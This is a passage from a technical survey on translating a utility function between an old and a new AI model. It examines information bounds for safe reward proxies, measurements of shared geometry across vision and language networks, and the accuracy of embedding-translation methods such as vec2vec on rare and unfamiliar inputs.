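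The example also shows a limit of the earlier guarantee that a value error of at most η everywhere keeps regret to at most 2η. Rewards here run from −1 to 100 and the error is 6, so the guarantee allows a loss of 12. But the agent can only achieve values between −1 and 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out even the worst of them. For the guarantee to be useful, a map's worst-case error has to be small compared with the differences between the results the agent can bring about, and those differences may be far smaller than the range of the utility function.

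### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In the 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues ask what every safe proxy must have in common. A designer has preferences over outcomes, given as rewards between −1 and 1, and sets a proxy for them before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V, which they set between two levels. The first is the best average performance a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Such a policy is mostly useless and harmless, like a robot with untrained controls that falls over. The second is the performance of a highly capable agent that maximizes an objective unrelated to those preferences. The researchers expect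 the second level to be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

Their main theorem states that if a proxy's expected performance reaches V, then

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

The left side is the mutual information, in bits, between the proxy and the true rewards. The baseline b is the expected reward from pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability p is the highest of these chances.

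A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome highest in every group. For the highest-ranked outcome in a group to be safe half the time, rather than the 1 percent expected by chance, the proxy needs at least 2.33 bits of information. The groups are independent, so the proxy needs at least about 2.3 million bits in total.

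| Attainability p | Threshold V | Baseline b | Bits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2,300 |
| one in a million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 210,000 |
| one in a million | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.3 million |
| one in a million | 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.5 million |
| one in a million | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 9 million |
| one in a billion | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.3 billion |

Attainability affects the requirement most. Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the requirement by a thousand. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies it by about 26, and making the baseline 10,000 times smaller multiplies it by only about four.

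Marklund and colleagues also prove that a designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits. But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. If the designer supplies the information by comparing pairs of outcomes, each comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

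The paper reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by arguing that specifying one outcome, such as the whole future record of a coding agent's work, might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But in the formula, the information required for each entry depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of an outcome's description. For an entry to require a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This is conceivable if outcomes are very long records and nearly all of them are worthless, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

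### Limited capability

A proxy with too little information can still be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from the policies that look equally good without any information. The agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that starting point, so a small λ keeps it close to the start. They prove that for any number of bits K, however small, there is a proxy with at most K bits and a λ above zero for which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the policies that look equally good sometimes turn out better than others.

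The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. When λ is close to zero, the noise cancels out on average, and the agent slightly favors the better policies.

The gain may be tiny. Suppose two treatments look the same but yield utilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the proxy is a tenth of the utility plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy carries about 0.00004 bits of information about which treatment is better. Choosing at random gives an average utility of 0.85, and no value of λ raises this by more than 0.0003. The theorem also doesn't specify which λ to use, so, as with quantilizers, designers would have to find a safe level of restraint in some other way.

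### Whether the bit count applies to translation

The information bound assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning the value of one water supply gives no information about the value of any other. Real utility functions have patterns, so their values are not independent in this way. If a utility function can be written in 10,000 bits, no proxy, including a perfect copy, can share more than 10,000 bits with it. If the formula requires 2.3 million bits, its assumptions must be false for that function.

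Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward within a group and independent rewards across groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of a group. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, which makes a group as hard to attain as any of its members.

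The bound can be much smaller when there are many ways to supply clean water. Suppose there are a million, each possible in one environment in a million, independently of the others. At least one of them is then possible in 63 percent of environments, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four. A waterworks is closer to this case, since most sources of water have some treatment that works.

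A translated utility also violates the assumption that the designer fixes the proxy knowing nothing about the environment beyond what the true rewards reveal. Engineers fit the translation map to a new model that has already learned from the environment, and that model may have learned on its own to distinguish clean water from contaminated water. If one of a million features in the new model tracks contamination, identifying it takes only about 20 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid the problem by learning directly from the environment what the designer wants.

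These objections remove the lower bound for many translation maps, but they don't make any map safe. The bound is only a necessary condition, and a proxy can contain far more information than the bound requires and still be catastrophic. Suppose the new model has two features that agree on all normal supplies except the one that the water-supply map misreads. Choosing between them takes one more bit of information, but a test on 10,000 states from normal operation has only a 1 percent chance of providing it.

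## Measurements of shared geometry across neural networks

If two separately trained networks placed the same inputs at nearly the same distances from one another, there would be a near-isometry between them, and the theorems of Hyers, Ulam and their successors would limit how far it could be from an exact isometry. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a review of work on text, images, sound and brain recordings, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue that independently trained representations are nearly isomorphic because simple linear maps often align them. But a linear map can stretch one direction a hundred times more than another, so its success doesn't show that the distances match. The networks might match only in which items are close to which. Three studies from 2026 tested this by comparing vision models with language models, and they reached different conclusions.

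### Two measures of similarity

To compute mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, researchers run the same items through both networks and list each item's k nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all items. It doesn't depend on how far away those neighbours are.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) depends on the distances between representations. For each network, one subtracts the mean from the representations and tabulates the dot product for every pair of items. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors. It equals 1 exactly when all distances agree up to a common scale factor. If each representation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists.

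Suppose a new model places two clean water supplies at 0 and 1 on a line, two cloudy ones at 10 and 11, and two contaminated ones at 20 and 21. The old model has the clean supplies in the same places but swaps the cloudy and contaminated pairs. Every supply has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect, but CKA is only 0.25.

CKA can also be high when nearest-neighbour overlap is low. If four supplies are at 0, 9, 20 and 29 in one model and at 0, 11, 20 and 31 in the other, CKA is 0.99. The overlap is only 0.5, because the two middle supplies have different nearest neighbours in the two models.

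### Correcting for chance

Unrelated networks also score above zero. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. The chance level for CKA can be much higher. If both representations are random noise with as many coordinates as there are items, CKA is about 0.5. It approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows, because the items become about equally far apart and the two tables of dot products look alike. Larger models tend to have wider representations, which can raise the chance level for CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, so a larger model has more chances to get a high score by coincidence.

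Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their images, recomputed the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this at least 200 times. They used the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold. If the real score is at or below the threshold, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise, it is the real score minus the threshold, divided by 1 minus the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

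Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45. For a score based on orthogonal Procrustes, the alignment method that Maystre and colleagues analysed, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a subset of the pairs. For neighbour overlap, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods and that there is little evidence of convergence on a shared global geometry. However, calibration mainly removed the growth in global similarity, and all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both global and neighbourhood scores.

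They also tested distances between close neighbours, using a version of CKA that gives two items at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, most pairs of models were no more alike than expected by chance. They interpret this as the models agreeing on which items are close but not on how close they are. The test may not be sensitive enough to show this, because two items half a unit apart get a weight of about four millionths. If few items are closer than that, the tables of weights contain almost no information about distances.

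Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose an explanation for the pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. In their model, each item has a few attributes out of a large set, and a network represents the item as a weighted sum of attribute vectors plus noise. Items that share many attributes are close together in every good network, but how close depends on the weights, attribute vectors and noise, which differ between networks.

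### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed both the scale and the type of measurement at once, since they mainly compared local relations with global distances. The paper measures global relations using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree on 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of length. On the same kind of test with 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally grew with model size, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97. The paper concludes that networks converge on both local and global relations.

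They then weighted each shared link by how similar its lengths were in the two models. After rescaling each model's distances so that the 90th percentile was 1, they gave a shared link with lengths d₁ and d₂ a weight of exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/t), where a smaller tolerance t reduces the weight of mismatched links more sharply. The last column below gives the average within-family rank correlation between language model size and weighted neighbour overlap.

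| Tolerance t | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept | Correlation with language-model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 |
| 0.0001 | practically 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 |

The scores had to fall as the tolerance shrank, as You et al. acknowledge, because no two real networks match exactly. But how fast they fell gives a rough idea of the size of the mismatches. If the mismatches |ln(d₁/d₂)| followed an exponential distribution with mean b, the share kept would be 1/(1 + b/t). Setting b to 0.16 gives 86, 38 and 6 percent for the first three tolerances, very close to the figures for neighbour overlap. So even when two models agree that an item is a neighbour, they typically disagree about its distance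 by roughly 15 to 20 percent. This is only an estimate, because calibration and the choice of the best layers also affect the scores.

The weaker trend with model size is better evidence that the networks are not converging on distances. The trend had already dropped by more than half at a tolerance of 0.1, where many links still count. The strictest tolerances are less informative. If the models share a tenth of their 10,240 neighbour relations, the total weight at t = 0.0001 is less than that of one perfectly matching link, so the trend there may be mostly noise. The trend held up better for vision models, with a correlation of 0.71 between size and weighted neighbour overlap at a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 0.76 when lengths were ignored.

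### Whether calibration hid convergence

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such studies conflict partly because they apply tests of different strength. The strongest test requires all distances to match. A weaker test requires them to match up to a common scale factor, which is what a CKA of 1 means, and a still weaker one requires only that their order from shortest to longest match. Two networks that agree on this order also have the same neighbour lists and spanning tree, but the reverse does not hold. If one network's distances were the square roots of the other's, their order, neighbour lists and trees would be identical, but their CKA could be well below 1.

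They also question the calibration. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest in layers whose representations vary in many directions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if the best real score comes from another layer. Suppose the best score rises from 0.5 in a small model to 0.6 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The calibrated score then falls from 0.29 to 0.20. Shi and colleagues found this kind of change in three of four families of language models. The trends below are average rank correlations between model size and CKA.

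| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the Pythia family, CKA grew faster than the threshold, so the trend persisted, although Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop. The trend had the same sign in all four families when they calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer instead of taking the best layers. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

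The evidence for their explanation is only suggestive. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The explanation implies that calibration should barely affect an unbiased version of CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend within each family by at most 0.06. But across Gröger and colleagues' 204 pairs, the trend for unbiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, and it is not clear why.

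Their objection to the spanning trees is more convincing. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example with six supplies, each model's tree has three links within the pairs and two between them. The two trees share all three links within pairs but neither link between pairs, so their overlap is 0.6 even though the cloudy and contaminated supplies have swapped places. In tests on 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88 percent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. Such links make up about 85 percent of each tree, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models.

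Shi and colleagues tested whether the networks agree on the order of distances and differ only by a smooth distortion, which a single curve could correct. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's. After they allowed for a change of scale and a constant shift, the best increasing curve removed at most about another 0.1 percent of the discrepancy in the typical pair. The rest was irregular, so no single increasing curve would recover the distances.

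### Settled and disputed points

All three studies found that separately trained vision and language models share more relations than chance would produce, and none found close agreement on distances. They differ on whether agreement on distances improves as models grow, and on whether shared relations extend much beyond nearest neighbours. Even the growth of neighbour overlap depends on the method of measurement. Shi and colleagues found a trend of 0.84 at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models when they clipped extreme coordinates, as the earlier studies did, and −0.92 when they did not. The language models in the main comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, so the trends may not extend to current systems.

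Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of test items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) searched for nearest neighbours among up to 15 million captioned images. With more images available, each model's nearest neighbour was a better match, but the vision model and the language model usually had different ones. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, the median overlap between vision and language models for the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) also fell, from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The lower figure is still about 14 times the chance level. Ten neighbours are the closest 4 percent of the smaller set but the closest 0.06 percent of the larger one, so the larger set tests much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

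A utility function may depend on those finer distinctions. For example, it may have to separate supplies on either side of a legal limit, and agreement on broad groups of similar supplies does not help with that.

### Networks of the same kind

Matching a model to a retrained version of itself is easier than matching images to text. For Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point, neighbour overlap hardly declined as the test set grew. Whether such networks represent the same distances can depend on how they were trained. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input with one linear map and reconstructs it with another. The second map can undo any invertible stretching by the first, so the task does not fix the distances between compressed representations. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of networks came within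 0.01 of a perfect CKA score, however much data they were trained on. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the distances matched reliably from about 4,000 training examples.

In an experiment on image classifiers trained with weight decay on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on distances, to within a preset tolerance, in the nine-dimensional layer that the researchers tested. Designers who expect to replace a model might therefore be able to train both versions so that their distances agree. This is less likely to work if the new model has a different objective. In another experiment, all 64 pairs of image networks trained with two different objectives failed even the test on neighbour lists.

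### From similar neighbours to values

The earlier bound of 2Lδ on regret requires a limit δ on how far the map can misplace any state, which neighbour agreement does not provide. Suppose engineers use the positions of the six supplies in the new model as if they were positions in the old one. Every supply still has the right nearest neighbour, but the contaminated supplies, at 20 and 21, land exactly where the old model has the cloudy ones, 10 units from their correct positions. If cloudy water has a utility of 0.8 and contaminated water 0, an agent that cannot reach a clean supply will choose a contaminated one and lose 0.8.

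The distance measurements suggest that an isometric map would be too imprecise for pairs of networks like these. Suppose two neighbouring states are half a unit apart in the old model and 16 percent closer together in the new one. An exact isometry must then misplace at least one of them by 0.04 or more. If utility changes by up to 5 per unit, the guarantee allows a loss of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee would also have to cover the worst mismatch, and 16 percent is only a typical one. A map that can bend and stretch may do better, and a later section covers the accuracy of fitted maps.

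These scores are all averages over test items, so they can hide a single misread state, just as an average map error can. Networks may also agree least on rare items. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found more neighbour overlap for the more frequent words. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise.

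## Measurements of translation accuracy and of where errors fall

CKA and neighbour overlap compare two networks without translating anything. A more direct test is to fit a map from one network to the other, translate items not used in the fitting, and measure how close each translation is to the second network's own vector for that item. The best maps between text models identify the right item almost every time, but their translations are still far from the correct vectors. Much less is known about their accuracy on rare or unfamiliar items.

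### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues developed vec2vec, a method that translates between text-embedding models, most of which produce vectors of 768 numbers. It learns from a million unpaired vectors per model.

To translate a vector from model A to model B, an input adapter (a small neural network for model A) first carries it into a shared space. A second network, common to both models, processes it there. An output adapter for model B then turns the result into one of B's vectors. Another pair of adapters handles the opposite direction. Training adjusts all these parts together to meet four requirements:

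- Translated vectors should look like genuine ones. Extra networks called discriminators learn to tell the two apart, while the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space, where vectors from A and B should look alike. This is adversarial training.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model and back should also return to where it started, which is called cycle consistency.
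- The dot products between translated vectors should match those between the originals.

A map could meet the first requirement and still pair every text with the wrong partner, as long as the whole set of translations had the right shape. The other requirements make such mismatching harder. For one pair of models, dropping either the dot-product requirement or cycle consistency reduced the share of correctly matched texts from 91 percent to zero.

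The four requirements can't exclude every wrong map. If the embeddings of water supplies are spread symmetrically between contaminated and clean, a reflection that swaps contaminated with clean meets all four. Real embeddings are usually asymmetric enough to show which orientation is correct, but training is unreliable. Only 3 of 15 training runs between unrelated models reached 80 percent accuracy within a fixed training budget, compared with 14 of 15 between related models. Jha and colleagues therefore report the best of several runs.

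### Ordinary text and medical records

They tested the maps on 65,536 passages from the collection used for training, which consists of search queries and answers from Wikipedia, and then on 8,192 hospital records. The table gives their three measures of map error: the average cosine with the correct vector, how often that vector was the nearest of 8,192 (top-1 accuracy), and its average rank. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. GTE, E5 and Stella share a base network, BERT, while GTR uses a different one.

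| Translation | Cosine, ordinary text | Top-1 | Mean rank | Cosine, medical records | Top-1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 100% | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.87 | 99% | 5.19 | 0.86 | 54% | 17.7 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 2.88 | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 2.56 | 0.66 | 1% | 1,030 |

Of the 20 translations between five text models, Stella to GTE is the best, and E5 to GTR has the lowest cosine and top-1 accuracy. The size of the misses also matters, because a more accurate map can make much worse mistakes. When the map from E5 to GTR misses, the correct vector typically ranks around tenth. The map from GTE to E5 misses only about one text in 100, but the correct vector's average rank is 5.19 across all texts, so in those misses it must be several hundred places down on average.

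Jha and colleagues conclude that their maps are robust to unfamiliar text. This is mostly true of tweets, where 19 of the 20 translations had a top-1 accuracy of at least 80 percent, although each tweet had only 800 candidates. On the medical records, 18 of the 20 had a top-1 accuracy of 60 percent or less. Hospital records resemble one another, which makes the test harder, but for at least one pair of models, GTE and E5, the map also lost some of the information in the vectors. These two models are similar enough that one can look up GTE's vector directly among E5's. This finds the right medical record 98 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent after translation.

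From GTR to E5, the average cosine fell by 0.01 while top-1 accuracy fell from 84 percent to 1 percent, so an engineer who monitored only the cosine would have missed the failure.

### Converting similarity into distance

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. The best average cosine, 0.92, therefore corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of 0.40, and the worst, 0.74, to a distance of 0.72. Unrelated vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart.

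With L = 5, as in the earlier example, a displacement of 0.40 allows a value error of 2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative. Keeping the loss to at most 0.1, as in that example, requires a displacement of at most 0.01 at every state, which means a cosine of at least 0.99995. If the displacement were 0.40 everywhere, the same guarantee would hold only for utility functions with L no greater than 0.125. Such a function could vary by at most 0.25 over the whole space, since vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Because 0.40 is a typical displacement, the worst case may be much larger.

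The bound may be too pessimistic for ordinary states. If the utility depends on only one of 768 directions and the map's errors are spread evenly across them, a displacement of 0.40 moves a state by only about 0.014 along that one, and the typical value error is 0.07. But Jha and colleagues do not report errors by direction, and an optimizer would search for states where the error in that direction is unusually large.

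High top-1 accuracy suggests another remedy, which is to store the old model's vectors for many known states and replace each translated vector with the nearest stored one. If the nearest vector belongs to the correct state, this removes the map error completely. It can't do so for a state that isn't stored, such as a water supply that the optimizer has just devised.

Even a perfect top-1 score on this test would support only mild optimization. If none of the 65,536 passages failed, the failure rate would be below about one in 22,000 with 95 percent confidence. If each failure could cause an error as large as the whole range of utility, the density-ratio inequality would guarantee an expected error under 0.01 of that range only for best-of-N with up to about 200 candidates. The published scores are weaker evidence still, because a score that rounds to 100 percent could include about 300 failures.

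### A linear map

Training vec2vec takes between one and seven days on a GPU. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces this training with a procedure that produces a linear map in less than ten minutes on a CPU.

1. Subtract each model's mean vector from all its vectors and rescale them to length 1.
2. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters, and match the two sets of clusters so that their tables of similarities agree as well as possible. Repeat this 30 times, because a single matching is often wrong.
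3. Describe every vector by its similarity to each cluster centre. Use these descriptions to pair each vector of the first model with the average of its 50 nearest counterparts in the second.
4. Find the rotation or reflection that best fits these makeshift pairs.
5. Translate a sample of vectors, pair each with the average of its new nearest neighbours, and fit again. After many rounds, make one last correction using 500 clusters.

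With 60,000 texts, 8,192 of them for testing, Dar got a top-1 accuracy of 96 to 100 percent for all 20 translations and average ranks between 1.00 and 1.10. The two translations that were hardest for vec2vec, between E5 and GTR, reached 96 and 98 percent. But the average cosines were only 0.49 to 0.71, which correspond to distances of 1.01 to 0.76 between unit vectors.

These cosines look worse than those of vec2vec mainly because of the first step. Dar estimates that the mean vector accounts for roughly 30 to 70 percent of a typical vector's length. At 70 percent, a map that ignored the text and always returned the mean would get an average cosine of 0.7. Similarly, in Jha and colleagues' comparisons, a baseline that blends the vectors of many candidate texts reached a cosine of 0.83 from GTR to E5, the same as vec2vec, although its average rank of 3,888 was close to random. So part of a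 high cosine reflects what all texts have in common, whereas a utility function has to depend on how states differ.

With the mean removed, unrelated texts usually have cosines near zero, so even a cosine of 0.5 is enough to identify the right text among thousands. This fits the earlier finding that which items are neighbours is more consistent across networks than the distances between them. Finding the right item is therefore much easier than placing it accurately enough for a steep utility function.

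### Images and text without pairs

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to maps between image models and language models. Their method, GeoWarP, also starts by matching clusters, then alternates between pairing images with captions one to one and refitting the rotation. They measured accuracy by the share of captions that land closer to an image than its true caption does. This share is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for random guessing.

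Averaged over 21 pairs of models, GeoWarP scored 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223. Among 10,000 captions, a score of 0.154 means that about 1,540 wrong captions rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions, scored 0.0006, which is about six wrong captions. The unpaired map captures broad categories, such as the type of scene, but often misses details. For the water supply, it might distinguish a reservoir from a river but not clean water from contaminated water.

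The study also shows that unpaired fitting can be unreliable. Schnaus and colleagues averaged results on text over random starts instead of taking the best run. Vec2vec scored 0.41, not far from chance, and mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003 on the same test. The researchers point out that choosing the best run requires some paired examples, and that unpaired data cannot yet reliably show whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

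Engineers who replace a model will usually still have the old one, so they can make paired examples. In a test with one image model and one language model, GeoWarP with 20 pairs matched or beat five of seven other methods that had 1,000 pairs.

### Common and rare words

Jha et al. and Dar report only averages over each test set, without separating common subjects from rare ones, and the main image results are also averages. Older studies of word translation report accuracy by word frequency. Researchers trained word embeddings separately for each language, so that each word's vector reflected the contexts in which it appeared. They then fitted a map between the languages and checked whether a word's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation.

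Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, suspected that the usual test dictionaries overstated the accuracy of these maps, because most entries were among the 10,000 most frequent words. They built 40 dictionaries that also included rare inflected forms. For translation from Catalan to Portuguese, which are closely related, accuracy was 83 percent for the 10,000 most frequent words but 40 percent for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

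The maps handled common grammatical forms, even of rare words, much better than rare forms. They translated 57 percent of singular nouns correctly from French to Spanish, but only 1.5 percent of commands addressed to several people. An uncommon form of a familiar verb is somewhat like the misread water supply, which comes from an unusual combination of ordinary settings.

Accuracy was also lower between more distant languages. *Combining Static Word Embeddings and Contextual Representations for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard method without a dictionary was 78 percent accurate from English to Spanish, 51 percent to Arabic and 34 percent to Chinese. A training dictionary of 5,000 words raised accuracy for Chinese to 52 percent but made no real difference for Spanish.

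But their results by frequency show no drop for rare words, and *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), which mapped images to English words, found the opposite trend. It fitted a linear map on paired examples and counted a translation as correct if the right word was among the 100 nearest.

| Test | Frequent words | Middle | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan to Portuguese, with rare inflections (Czarnowska and colleagues) | 83% | not given here | 40% |
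| English to German, dictionary words (Zhang and colleagues) | 68% | 67% | 70% |
| Images to English words, top 100 (*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*) | 25% | 56% | 64% |

The German result probably reflects the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues tested only words in an existing dictionary, so their rare words were ones someone had thought worth including. In the image experiment, common words often have several meanings, which a single vector averages. Accuracy was 57 percent for words with one meaning and 25 percent for words with four or more. The rare words were also names of things that can be photographed, such as a socket wrench.

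Rarity alone doesn't determine where a map fails. A common concept with several meanings may translate worse than a rare one with a single clear meaning. Many words for human values, such as "safe" and "healthy", are common and have several meanings, so engineers who test only rare states could miss errors in translating them.

### Rare concepts and unfamiliar inputs

Studies of rare concepts provide only indirect evidence about the error of a map between two models, because they measure how well individual models handle those concepts. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested language models on rare words. On one of its tasks, the gap between the best and worst models was up to 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most frequent. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared real photographs with the output of four image generators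 and found that rare concepts tended to show larger mismatches. If two models have learned different things about a rare concept, even a well-fitted map may be unable to translate it accurately.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the final-layer activity of language models becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions as inputs move away from familiar data. A map fitted on ordinary inputs may therefore have to translate patterns that were rare or absent in the data used to fit it.

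*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar problem in image classifiers. The researchers tested the classifiers on microscope images and rangoli (decorative patterns from South Asia), neither of which was a category the classifiers had learned. Activations varied much more among images of the same unfamiliar kind than among images of a familiar kind, and the classifiers assigned the unfamiliar images of each kind to many unrelated categories.

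This is a problem for the tests as well as the maps, because the tests treat the second network's own vector as correct. On familiar inputs, that vector is a reasonable stand-in for the ideal map's answer. But if the second network has no coherent representation of an input, a translation can match its vector perfectly and still have the wrong meaning. For example, if the old water model has never encountered a new pollutant and represents it as harmless, an accurate map into that model will reproduce the mistake. Bangachev and colleagues also remark that one can hardly expect two networks to agree at all on inputs extremely far from the training data.

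### Features that only one model has

Engineers might try to define a utility function on individual features instead of whole vectors. They could look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions seem to have a clear meaning, but they depend on how the dictionary was trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two dictionaries for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features, though they were trained identically except for their random starting points.

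In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 dictionaries on activations from the language model GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44 percent for those that nearly always did. The unstable features often responded to things like punctuation or fragments of words.

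The results are somewhat reassuring because the unstable features, though they differed from run to run, together covered much the same region of the activation space. A map of whole vectors could therefore preserve information that a feature-by-feature match would lose. Removing unstable features also did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. But this test measured average performance on ordinary text, and a feature that signals a rare disaster would hardly affect that average.

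Those dictionaries described the same network. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared two different networks, Qwen and Llama, using a dictionary with separate sections for shared features and for features found in only one model. A feature exclusive to Qwen controlled censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one exclusive to Llama controlled narratives of American exceptionalism. The researchers chose in advance to reserve 5 percent of the dictionary for exclusive features, so that figure does not measure how much the models differ. But the examples suggest that some differences concern politics and values. If a utility function depends on a feature with no counterpart in the new model, there may be no ideal mapping to approximate.

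### Whether the tests use the right data

Vision models learn mostly from photographs people chose to take, and language models from text people chose to write. Both kinds of data are largely about the same everyday objects and events, divided into categories that people find useful. Networks trained on them could agree because they learned the same human view of the world, and not because there is only one sensible way to represent it. In that case, their agreement on more data of this kind would be poor evidence that they also agree about states people have never photographed, described or measured.

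*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) cites an earlier result that models trained on unrelated data do not align. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity of trained language models to shared data and architecture. In its experiments, CKA averaged 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for models with random weights, which suggests that high similarity doesn't require shared knowledge. The result is weaker evidence about why trained models are similar, because CKA can be high by chance.

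Supporters of the convergence hypothesis can reply that broader training data would bring models into closer agreement. Huh and colleagues argued that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. If so, networks trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together should agree about more. Schnaus and colleagues found some evidence of wider agreement when they applied GeoWarP to models from fields including medicine, chemistry and astronomy. It worked where the models' geometry was similar enough. It worked less well when the images and captions came from different collections, with an average score of 0.236 instead of 0.154 (lower is better).

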